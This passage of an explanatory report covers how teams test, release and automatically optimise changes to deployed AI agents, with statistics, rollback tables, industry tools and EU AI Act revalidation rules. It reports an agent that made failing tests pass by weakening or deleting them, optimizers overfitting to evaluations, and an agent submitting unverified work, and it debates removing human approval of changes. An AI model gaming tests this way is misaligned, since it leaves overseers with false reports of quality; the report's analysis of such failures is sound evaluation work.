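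Testing both versions on the same tasks takes 1,220 runs in total, compared with about 5,900 on separate samples. With only 100 tasks, the same rates would mean five losses and two gains. When the versions disagree on seven tasks, chance alone produces at least five losses 23% of the time, so detecting a 3% drop such as the one Anthropic measured in Claude Code takes a large evaluation.

The saving in tasks shrinks when some results change for reasons unrelated to the fix. Kübler and colleagues reran the same model at temperature zero, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. A different engine or different hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%, and on one set of questions a moderate temperature raised it to about 20%. If 20% of the shop's tasks changed, with 11.5% getting worse and 8.5% getting better, the net fall would still be 3 points, but detecting it would take about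 1,740 tasks. Running each task several times and comparing its average result under both versions removes some of this noise.

The number of changed answers is by itself a poor guide to whether accuracy fell. Two compressed versions of the same Llama model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of their answers. The first version's losses and gains cancelled out, but the second's accuracy fell by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions, a result that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 trials.

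To find out whether a fix broke something else, the shop also has to check each kind of request separately, such as gift cards and late parcels. If it tests 12 kinds at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of the 12 p-values with a threshold of 5%/12, or about 0.4%, the next with 5%/11, and so on. These stricter thresholds make it harder to confirm a real loss in one small group.

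### Getting by with fewer runs

*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) reports an average cost of $3.58 per run for an IBM agent. At that price, even a 1,220-run comparison would cost about $4,400.

Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is clear enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. The shop keeps a running total, adding $\ln(0.8/0.9) = -0.12$ for each success and $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$ for each failure. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, the agent passes when the total falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$ and fails when it rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$.

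Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. If the true success rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same risks. The average is higher if the true rate is between those two values.

Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of 85%, and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

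In Bhardwaj's main comparison, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which is 78% fewer. But every agent succeeded in every run, so the test stopped at the same point each time and there were no regressions to detect. The 78% reduction is therefore what a team can expect for an agent that never fails. Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints" of the traces, which summarise features such as tool use and output length, and reports that they detected 86% of behavioural changes while pass rates detected none. Since success never fell, this shows that fingerprints can detect changes in behaviour, but not that they can detect harmful ones.

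Another way to save is to run only some of the tasks. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They used 287 past runs to develop methods for estimating the full score and 287 later runs to test them. The table gives the average error when a method ran 200 questions:

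| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choice of questions | 1.79 points |
| Fixed subset across all levels of difficulty | 1.40 points |
| Each question chosen from the answers so far | 1.03 points |

To build the fixed subset, She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty from past results, divided the questions into 200 groups by difficulty and took the middle question from each group. Reusing old results for questions that rarely changed did worse than random choice at a similar cost. Meta's team adopted the fixed subset despite its larger error, because its questions can run in parallel and every version of the agent answers the same ones. The subset also worked on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points.

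A subset that estimates the overall score with little error can still miss regressions, and She and Lin did not measure how many theirs missed. If 5% of tasks got worse and 2% got better, running all 519 questions would give a 73% chance of detecting the drop, compared with 36% for 200 questions. At Datadog, a new way for the agent to reason about tools did very well on a small subset, but the weekly run of the full set revealed a regression. She and Lin also advise teams to run the full benchmark periodically.

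Kübler and colleagues choose questions differently. They ran a model ten times on about 12,000 questions and dropped the 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the answers that switched when they compressed the model. This lets developers compare versions with fewer questions, but it would be a bad rule for tests made from incidents. The repaired agent should pass the lamp test every time, so the rule would drop that test, and the shop needs it to notice if the agent starts failing again.

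### Can the scores be trusted?

All these calculations assume that the tests score each run correctly. Scoring can go wrong when the correct answer changes with the data. Vo and colleagues tested an IBM agent that divides a company's revenue among nine applications according to the computing resources each one uses. They wrote a script that queries the same live systems as the agent and recalculates the expected amounts for each run, instead of storing them. For a second task, which also involved costs, stored answers would have been out of date in 80 of 120 runs.

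Their 240 runs covered three models, two harnesses and two versions of the instructions. The final numbers were right in 175 runs, but 162 of those runs broke at least one other rule, for example by skipping a required step or passing on inconsistent data. Such a run may get the right result by luck and fail when the data change. But the researchers chose some of the rules themselves, so breaking one was not necessarily a defect. The experiment also compared fixed versions, so it doesn't show how well the tests would work as the live systems change over months.

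But a live answer can be wrong for the same reason as the agent's. A script that read the same `date` field would also have approved the lamp refund. The expected answer should therefore come from independent evidence where possible.

The IBM results also show that developers need to test a prompt change in every harness that uses the prompt. On the revenue task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.9 points lower with the second version of the instructions in Codex, but 1.2 points higher in Claude Code.

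The shop needs an LLM judge for questions such as whether a refusal was clear, and the judge's errors make a regression harder to detect. Suppose the judge passes 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. If the true pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, the measured rate falls only from 80% to 77.75%, and comparing the versions on separate samples takes about 5,200 runs per version instead of 2,900.

A team can reduce such errors by asking the judge narrower questions. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) compared two methods on SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent their team operates. In the first, a model scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the second, the model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text reached a conclusion, and fixed rules turned its responses into a score. Two Claude models judged the same material independently.

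| Measure of agreement between the judges | Direct judgment | Yes-or-no questions and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in scores that came from the answers themselves | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa for how well a conversation went | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The gain in the first row is small. Ren and Ahn also dropped questions on which the judges disagreed too much. For instance, one judge found 53 cases of exaggerated claims and the other found 15.

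Judges can agree and still be wrong, especially when both come from the same company. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first showed the judges only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. The judges rated 90% of the reports free of contradictions. When given the full text of 20 reports, they rated only 5% free of contradictions. Developers can find errors that the judges share only by comparing the judges' decisions with those of careful human readers, which Ren and Ahn had not yet done. Vo and colleagues checked 60 of their judge's decisions and agreed with 57, but with so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 86% to 98%.

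### Releasing the fix in stages

Datadog uses a staged release, also called a canary release, for every change to its software and automatically stops the release if measurements show a problem. Before a staged release, a team can run the new version alongside the old one, which is called shadow running. The new version receives copies of real requests, but customers never see its replies, and stand-ins replace any tool that changes something. Shadow running works best for the first reply, because the customer's later messages respond to what the old version wrote and may not fit the new version's replies.

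A small rollout stage reveals obvious failures but can't confirm a fix for a rare one. At a share of 5%, the new version would handle only ten of the shop's 200 weekly requests about orders with several items. If the fix did nothing and the agent still misread 4% of these requests, the shop would need 74 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and collecting those would take more than seven weeks. If the first few days go well, the shop could shorten the wait by sending half of these requests to the new version.

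In an online experiment, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog now offers such experiments for agents. Online experiments include requests that no test author thought of, but they give less control than testing both versions on the same tasks, because each version serves different users.

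Ren and Ahn tested a release gate, a set of rules for blocking a new version, on records from 1,136 SharpInsight users. They split the users into random halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. Both halves had used the same agent, so any alarm was false. A test that treated each message as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. A few heavy users could shift a whole measure, and each measure could raise its own false alarm. After Ren and Ahn compared users instead of messages and adjusted the thresholds, the share of splits with a false alarm fell to 4.5%.

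They then planted defects in one half to see what the corrected gate would catch. For the gate to detect a rise in failed responses 80% of the time, the failure rate had to almost double, rising 3.2 percentage points from a base of 3.6%. The share of repeated requests had to rise by 18.1 points. With this number of users, the gate could stop a sharp decline in quality but not a slow one. They had not yet used it on a real release.

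A poorly chosen measure can also mislead developers about whether a fix worked. SharpInsight's users were more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), partly because many came back to repeat the request. A team that counted returning users as satisfied could have released a worse agent, believing it was better.

### What a rollback cannot undo

If the new version does badly, the shop can switch back to the old one within minutes, provided the supplier still offers the model the old version uses. Switching back also brings back the old fault, and it doesn't undo anything the new version has already done.

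| Action by the new version | Effect of the rollback | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Gave customers wrong information | New conversations get the old version | Contact the customers affected |
| Paid wrong refunds | None | Cancel pending payments, ask for the rest back |
| Stored wrong notes in memory | The old version may read and use them | Delete the notes written by that version |
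| Deleted records | None | Restore a backup, if there is one |

The shop can find the affected customers and notes only if its traces record which version acted. It can also limit the damage in advance. The first stage handles ten requests a week of at most €100 each, so the shop can't lose more than €1,000 a week on these orders. Holding payments for a day would give the team time to cancel them. The new version should need an employee's approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's account, until it has a long enough track record.

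### Overfitting to the regression suite

As the suite grows, engineers may start making changes that raise the agent's score without improving the agent. An instruction such as "check the sale status of blue rugs" would help the agent pass the original test but wouldn't help anyone else. Overfitting can also happen without such shortcuts. Suppose the engineers try ten wordings of an instruction, all with a true success rate of 80%, and run each 100 times. Chance moves each score by about 4 points, so the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. On new tasks, it will average 80%.

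*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent assigned to repair failing user-interface tests. In some cases, it made them pass by weakening what they checked or by deleting a test case. Whoever writes a fix, human or machine, should therefore need someone else's review to change the tests.

The main way to catch a fix that is too narrow is to test it on held-back variants, which its developers never saw. If the new version passes 98% of runs on the regression suite but only 80% on these variants, the fix is too narrow. Once engineers study the failures and adjust the prompt, those variants no longer count as held back. The developers then need new ones, and their latest incidents are a good source.

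Datadog recommends two sets of tasks. One contains each kind of request in proportion to real traffic, so its total score represents normal use. The other contains extra hard cases, so each important group is large enough to assess separately. If the shop put all its incident tests into one set, rare failures would dominate the score, and a fix for two similar rugs could outweigh slightly worse service for everyone else.

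Some fitting to old incidents is intentional, since the shop wants its agent to pass the lamp test every time. The pass rate on these tests shows whether known failures have returned, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent will fail on new requests. The tests also need maintenance. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, a test that requires the agent to refuse refunds after 45 days will fail even though the agent is behaving correctly, and an engineer who trusts the suite might wrongly restore the old rule.

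## Can the whole cycle be automated?

The shop's engineers worked by hand when they traced the wrong refund to the misread rug, wrote an instruction and tested it. Software can now do much of this work. Systems from IBM, Google and Microsoft search an agent's output for failures and help correct them, but people still decide which changes to adopt. Researchers have also built agents that rewrite another agent's harness without human help.

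### AgentFixer's detectors

IBM developed AgentFixer on CUGA, its multi-agent system for office work. According to Mulian and colleagues, about 38% of CUGA's task failures came from output the next program couldn't read, for example because a required field was missing. Most of AgentFixer's fifteen detectors therefore look for problems with formats, instructions and consistency. In this table, a schema is a list of the fields a message must contain.

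| What the detectors examine | Number | Problems they look for |
|---|---|---|
| User input, compared with the system prompt | 3 | Wrong schema, ignored instructions, wrong format |
| System prompt alone | 4 | Contradictions, examples that don't fit the task, missing edge cases, gaps in the examples |
| Output, compared with the system prompt | 3 | Wrong schema, ignored instructions, wrong format |
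| Characters and tokens in the output | 2 | Unusual characters, excessive repetition |
| Python code in the output | 1 | Syntax errors |
| Consistency between stages | 2 | Facts that changed between input and output, actions that don't match the stated reasoning |

Four of the detectors are fixed rules, and the other eleven are LLM judges that also explain each verdict and suggest three corrections. None of the detectors needs the right answer to the task, so a team can run them on live traces. But they can miss errors that look consistent. In the rug case, a detector that searches the input for the facts in the output might find nothing wrong, because €90 appears in the order, in the row for the other rug.

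Two further tools look for causes. One gives a model the raw outputs of a run. In a 200-megabyte log, it found that two agents had failed to add up the cost of an Amazon cart because they lacked the necessary tools, and the researchers confirmed this by reading the log. The other tool looks for patterns in the findings of nine detection components. It traced a set of schema violations to an input field named `applications` instead of `available_apps`.

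IBM's team ran CUGA with three models on 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. GPT-4o solved 14 tasks, Mistral Medium 10 and Llama 4 Maverick 8. The runs produced 1,940 model calls. The team dropped one task on which Mistral behaved erratically and analysed the remaining 1,865 calls.

The detection rates were 64% to 88%, far too high for every flag to mean a failure. The detectors react to any departure from the prompt, and models often recover from small ones. Four of the detectors examine only the system prompt, so if a prompt omits an edge case, they can flag every call that uses that prompt, whatever the agent does. AgentFixer rates its flags critical, moderate or minor, and counts gaps in a prompt's coverage as minor. Mulian and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much work the flags would save an engineer who had to read them.

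AgentFixer can also compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task by another model. Of the 24 tasks, 13 had both kinds of run, which gave 26 pairs. In 12 pairs, the researchers judged the explanation from the comparison better than the one from the failed run alone. In the other 14, they judged the two similar. In one task, CUGA had to work out how many days of a Spotify subscription remained. The explanation from the failed run alone pointed to the agent that writes the final answer, while the comparison showed that a different agent had rounded incorrectly. The method can't help with tasks that every model fails. The researchers rated the explanations by reading them and did not test whether the better ones led to better repairs.

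### What IBM's prompt changes achieved

Mulian and colleagues then revised CUGA's prompts and tested them on 204 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use working copies of websites, in this case the code-hosting site GitLab. They changed four parts of the system:

- **Planning:** the prompt ties each plan to the required schema.
- **Question answering:** new checks look for omitted or invented facts.
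- **Actions:** the agent bases each step on the definition of the interface it uses.
- **Task decomposition:** worked examples show how to divide up a complex task.

They also corrected examples that contradicted the instructions and gave each variable the same name in every prompt.

| Model | Success within three tries | Average success | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
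| GPT-4o | 47% → 52% | 41% → 45% | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 | 38% → 46% | 32% → 35% | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Medium | 35% → 42% | 30% → 34% | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

The last column is not an IBM result. It applies the paired test from the previous section, in its exact form, to the paper's counts of tasks gained and lost. For GPT-4o, where 11 tasks changed, the calculation is

$$p = \frac{2 \times (1 + 11)}{2^{11}} \approx 0.012.$$

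Only the GPT-4o result passes the usual 5% threshold. The three models together gained 30 tasks and lost 7, so the changes probably helped. But all three models worked on the same 204 tasks, so their results aren't three independent experiments. The counts for GPT-4o and Llama 4 also match an intermediate version of the prompts, with success rates of about 50% and 41%, so their $p$-values apply to smaller gains than the final ones.

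The average success rate, which matters more to a customer who gets one attempt, rose by only 3 or 4 points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AgentFixer. Its tools suggested corrections, but engineers chose and wrote the changes. The paper doesn't compare AgentFixer with ordinary prompt tuning, and an engineer reading failed runs for the same number of hours might have found the same contradictory examples. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer formatting errors. WebArena is a fixed benchmark, so the results don't show whether CUGA's users had fewer failures.

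In a separate experiment, the team gave GPT-4o all the diagnostic reports and asked it which agents to repair first. They then added a parser that tries to read each output strictly before attempting looser repairs. They report that parsing became more consistent, but give no figures.

### Agent Gym's correction rules

At many companies, the person who notices that an agent has misapplied a business rule can't change the agent. An engineer has to interpret the complaint, edit the prompt or code and release a new version. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework from Google Cloud that instead leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards.

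The published version processes invoices. After the agent decides on an invoice, an "investigation agent" compares the decision with a book of business rules and stops the case if the compliance score is below 60%. When its model flags a violation, it repeats the check twice and reports the violation only if all three checks agree. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of good decisions and catches 90% of violations. If the errors were independent, requiring all three checks to agree would reduce false flags to 0.1% of good decisions, but would also reduce the share of violations caught to 73%. Repeated runs of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so both effects will be weaker in practice.

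Next, a correction engine applies rules that experts have approved. Each rule consists of conditions and an action. Code evaluates the conditions using 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" or "is empty", so the same output always triggers the same rules. The action can take one of three forms:

- Code sets a field to a fixed value.
- A model works out the correct values for particular fields.
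- A model continues the process from the point where the agent stopped too early.

To add a rule, an expert opens a case and describes the mistake in ordinary language. A model drafts the rule. Code then checks that the format is valid, that the rule matches the expert's case and that it doesn't match other cases in a sample. The model cannot skip these checks because they are in code. If a check fails, the model widens or narrows the rule's conditions, up to three times. The expert sees a warning about any remaining unintended matches and decides whether to approve the rule.

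This procedure checks where a rule applies but not whether its correction is right, so Omran and colleagues overstate it when they say it guarantees a rule's correctness. The sample can also miss unintended matches. If a rule wrongly matches 1% of other cases, a sample of 50 will contain no wrong matches 61% of the time. The group plans to track whether corrected outputs turn out to be right.

Correcting an agent's output after its run works for an invoice decision that can wait, but it would be too late for the shop's refund agent, which pays the customer during the run. The shop would first have to change `issue_refund` to propose a payment and hold it until the correction engine had finished.

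Correction rules also accumulate. The group recommends moving a frequent correction into the agent if several people approve, and then retiring the rule. The current software doesn't automate this. The paper describes one working implementation and reports no gain in accuracy, so it shows that the design can run but not that it makes an agent more reliable.

### Microsoft's loop in Foundry

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. In *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry*, an account from November 2026, Microsoft describes a cycle that covers more of the steps than AgentFixer or Agent Gym:

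1. Software scores live traces, and an alert or a schedule starts the cycle.
2. Engineers check whether the cause is something other than the agent, such as a tool outage, a new mix of requests or a change in the scoring.
3. Software samples recent traces, and people check the correct outcome for each.
4. A program called Agent Optimizer proposes new instructions, tool descriptions or models, and ranks the candidates on validation tasks.
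5. An engineer reviews the selected candidate as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before they accept it.
6. Automated tests compare the old and new versions on tasks that the optimizer never saw.
7. If the new version passes, it handles 5% of new sessions, then 25%, and finally all of them.

Microsoft's example is a refund agent whose call to `submit_refund` times out without a result. The agent calls the tool again, which could pay the customer twice. The optimizer can add an instruction to check the status of the earlier request before retrying, and a code check fails any test run that contains two submissions. Microsoft adds that the payment system must also block duplicates. The data are synthetic, so the example explains the process but is not evidence that it works.

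The optimizer can change text and the choice of model, but not application code or permissions. The shop's best repairs for the lamp and the rug were changes to the tools' code and the ordering process, so an optimizer limited to instructions could have proposed only weaker repairs.

Microsoft describes a real customer, Gulf Air, which put a voice agent and a chat agent into use on 9 November 2026. The airline generated about 10,000 difficult business questions and tested the agents on selected questions from this set, usually in batches of 100. Engineers examined the failures, changed instructions and code, and ran the tests again. Colleagues who had not designed the tests found further problems. Gulf Air reported greater confidence in its agents, but Microsoft gives no before-and-after success rates, and the agents had only just gone live. Gulf Air's team also did by hand much of the work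 that Foundry's newer tools are meant to take over, and even those tools do not change the active agent automatically.

Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* explains why the builders of Foundry's optimizer kept a person in charge. In their example, an agent that approves business trips approved a $4,800 trip without checking the budget. A new rule about costs fixed that case but made the agent refer every emergency trip to a manager. The optimizer avoids this problem only if the tests include emergency trips. The builders had seen it propose fixes that passed the evaluation but made the agent worse on inputs the evaluation didn't cover. They don't say how often. When Microsoft (2026) announced the optimizer in June, it wrote that optimization "proves the change actually helped", but the builders' experience contradicts such a general claim.

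### Agents that rewrite a harness

Researchers have fully automated the search. In a typical set-up, a coding agent called the optimizer reads the harness's code and the results of failed runs, edits the harness and tests it again. After many attempts, the program selects the version that scores best on validation tasks. The researchers then run that version on held-out tasks to see whether the improvement carries over.

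*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful attempts to automate the whole cycle. Its optimizer diagnoses a small batch of failures and looks for evidence of other explanations before it edits a prompt, a tool or the control code. If the edit raises the score on that batch, the optimizer tests it on a development set. After each attempt, a model records which tasks the edit fixed and which it broke, and later attempts can combine successful edits from different versions. On held-out tasks, the success rate rose by 9.0 percentage points on GAIA2 (general assistant tasks), 9.6 on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work).

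Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no such gain. They used a different optimizer, with 45 Terminal-Bench tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. The average success rate of three models was 63.2% before and after optimization. With only 34 test tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points, but they would probably have detected one as large as AutoSaddler's.

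One likely reason for such differences is the quality of the original harness. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, let five models optimise harnesses of different strengths. They measure the share of the possible improvement that a new harness $H^+$ achieves over the original $H_0$,

$$g = \frac{s(H^+) - s(H_0)}{1 - s(H_0)},$$

where $s$ is the success rate on held-out tasks. The table converts their average gains back into success rates. GAIA is an earlier set of assistant tasks than GAIA2, and OpenCode is an existing coding agent.

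| Benchmark | Original harness | Success before | Average $g$ | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Empty shell | 0% | 0.310 | 31.0% |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 0.163 | 56.1% |
| GAIA | Research agent | 59.6% | 0.023 | 60.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Empty shell | 0% | 0.309 | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 34.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 | 39.2% |

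The optimizers gained about one percentage point when the original harness was already good, so a company whose engineers have already tuned its agent should expect much less than the headline gains in this field. When the optimizers had to start from nothing on GAIA, even the best combination of model and tools averaged 45%, less than OpenCode achieved without any optimization.

The largest of those gains also started from a weak harness. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an agent that fixes software bugs went from solving 2 of 40 held-out tasks (5%) to solving 16 (40%). An optimizer that could rewrite the whole harness produced an agent that solved 17, but that agent used nearly ten times as many tokens per task. Without the code that blocks the agent from stopping too early, it handed in more unverified work, and its success rate fell to 2.5%.

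Extra computation explains part of the gain elsewhere too. In one HarnessOpt-Bench run, Claude Opus 5 improved an agent that answers questions about documents partly by having it attempt each question three times in parallel, and later four, five and six times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared harness optimisation with running the original agent five times and letting it choose its best attempt. On Terminal-Bench, without access to the tests, repeated attempts raised average success from 68.2% to 72.3%, while harness optimisation lowered it to 67.4%. The shop could not copy this method directly, because an agent that attempts a refund five times could pay the customer five times.

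Harness changes did help in unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, tools and instructions while playing, and 43.3 when it could only refine its play. But the model made each new harness for the game it was playing, so the result is weak evidence of how harness changes would affect later tasks.

### Overfitting and repeated changes

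An automated search can try far more changes than an engineer can, so it has more chances to find one that fits only the tests. In 115 of 162 runs in HarnessOpt-Bench, the final harness's score on the held-out tasks was lower than the best validation score. Ursekar and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap came from overfitting and how much from differences between the two sets of tasks.

Other experiments also produced overfitted changes. In *MULTILOOP* (2026), the optimizer shortened every tool result to 30,000 characters. The change didn't carry over to the test questions, and the agent did worse than before. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), adding mathematical advice to the prompt raised accuracy on the training problems from 60% to 66.7%, but accuracy on the validation problems fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.2%.

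Companies that automate the loop will also run it repeatedly on the same agent. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* with three optimizers, one of them a product of their company, RELAI. Each optimizer tuned the agent on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks and then on a larger set that included new ones. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, expanded the agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly with lessons about individual tasks. After the first round, GEPA's agent passed 54.5% of runs on the larger set, compared with 56.8% for the original agent.

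That difference is tiny. The published percentages fit 22 tasks with two runs each, so GEPA's agent passed 24 of 44 runs and the original passed 25. The long list of task-specific lessons is better evidence of overfitting than the difference in scores.

RELAI's optimizer rejects any change that solves new tasks at the expense of old ones. The agent passed 72.7% of the larger task set before the optimizer had worked on the new tasks, and 77.3% afterwards. The test was small and RELAI has a commercial interest, but rejecting regressions during the search is sensible. The rule does need to allow for chance failures. Suppose an agent passes each of 50 old tasks 95% of the time. Even unchanged, it will fail at least one of them in 92% of test rounds, so a rule that rejected every version with a new failure would reject nearly every version.

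An optimised harness may also become less effective when its model is retired and must be replaced. On three of HarnessOpt-Bench's four benchmarks, every final harness kept only part of its gain when the researchers switched to other models. Replacing the model can therefore make another round of optimisation necessary.

It is less clear how much a good diagnosis contributes. Microsoft's builders found that a stronger diagnosing model helped more than any other single change, and Park and colleagues credit detailed diagnosis for part of AutoSaddler's success. But in HarnessOpt-Bench, optimizers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation results tended to gain less, and only 7 of 180 runs requested any full traces. This is only a correlation, and short summaries of each failure may have been enough for those tasks. Such summaries would probably not have been enough for the lamp refund,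 which produced no error.

### Should a person approve every change?

The table compares who does what in the main systems. AutoSaddler has no release step because its authors tested it only on benchmarks.

| Step | AgentFixer | Agent Gym | Foundry | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software flags model calls | Software checks decisions, experts report errors | Software scores live traces | Software scores benchmark runs |
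| Diagnose | Software suggests causes, engineers check them | An expert describes the error, a model interprets it | Engineers rule out outages, a model suggests causes | A model reads the traces |
| Redesign | Engineers write the changes | A model drafts a rule | A model drafts several versions | A model edits the harness |
| Re-test | Engineers run a benchmark | Code checks where the rule applies | Software runs held-out tests | Software runs held-out tests |
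| Release | Engineers decide | An expert approves the rule | An engineer approves, then software widens the release | None |

*The Agentic AI Engineer* (Sanftl and Özafşar, 2026) argues for removing the approval step. Sanftl and Özafşar run Mutagent, which sells software for improving agents. They see human review as the bottleneck because a company with hundreds of agents can't keep up if someone has to read 200 results after every experiment. They envision software that releases a change automatically once it passes the evaluations. According to its current documentation, their own product still requires approval.

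Requiring human approval for every change takes a lot of staff time. A company with 200 agents, each receiving one proposed change a week, would spend 100 hours a week on reviews if each took half an hour. The old fault also keeps causing harm while a repair waits for approval. People who approve dozens of changes a day may stop reading them carefully.

But having many agents also multiplies the mistakes that get past the tests. Suppose one proposed change in five is harmful and the tests miss 10% of the harmful ones. An agent with one proposed change a week would receive about one harmful change a year, and 200 such agents would receive about 208. Reviewers who caught half of these would spend about 5,200 hours a year to prevent 104 harmful changes, or 50 hours for each one. That time is well spent if the agent can delete customers' accounts, but not if the harm is a clumsy reply.

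Reviewers can catch some kinds of fault more easily than others. Anyone who opened GEPA's 195-line prompt could see that it contained lessons about individual tasks, even if its score looked good. Few people reading the new cost rule for business trips would have predicted its effect on emergencies, but a test with an emergency trip would have caught it. Microsoft, Google and Mutagent don't compare releases with and without human approval, so nobody knows yet how many regressions approval prevents.

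A company can automate the release of some changes and require approval for others. The shop could let software release a more clearly worded refusal, or a rule that sends more cases to employees, and roll the change back if complaints rise. A change that lets the agent pay larger refunds would still need approval. The optimizer should not be able to change the tests, the permissions or the release rules. HarnessOpt-Bench enforces such limits through the environment the optimizer runs in, not through instructions.

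Even if release were automatic, people would also still have to decide what counts as a correct outcome. In Foundry's loop, they check the expected result of each sampled trace before it reaches the optimizer. Without that check, tests based on the order's `date` field would have led the optimizer to favour versions of the agent that paid refunds like the lamp's.

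## When do laws and industry rules require a changed agent to be validated again?

In regulated industries, a company may need an authority's approval as well as its own tests before it releases a changed agent. Traditionally, the maker tests one version of a product, documents the results and sells that version once authorities approve it. An agent can differ from the tested version within a week, sometimes because a model supplier that took no part in the approval has changed the model. Companies could hardly update their agents if every change needed a new approval, but if no change did, the approval would soon apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

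### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. The Act covers agents because its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Whether an agent is high-risk usually depends on its purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, but the shop's refund agent is not.

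These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 in the areas above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Most systems on the market before those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to put off a redesign.

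**Monitoring.** Article 72 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This duty applies even when no change is known, so the monitoring could reveal the effects of an update that a supplier didn't announce. The European Commission plans a voluntary template for this monitoring, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

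**Serious incidents.** *Article 73* requires the provider to report these to the national authorities as soon as it has established a probable link to its system, and within these limits:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health | 15 days |

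The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities act within seven days, and their measures may include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The article's own starting date was 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

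The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For most systems in the high-risk areas listed in the Act, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Under EU guidance on product rules, companies can also reuse tests of anything the change didn't affect.

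CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to a hiring tool whose accuracy changes significantly when its vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor anticipated such a replacement in the first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to plan for many changes at the start, even though this makes the first assessment more work.

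The definition works less well when several systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates the scores under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not substantial. But the second system sets its alarm thresholds from those scores and may now work worse, even though nobody has changed it. The lamp refund had the same structure, with the orders database in place of the risk score.

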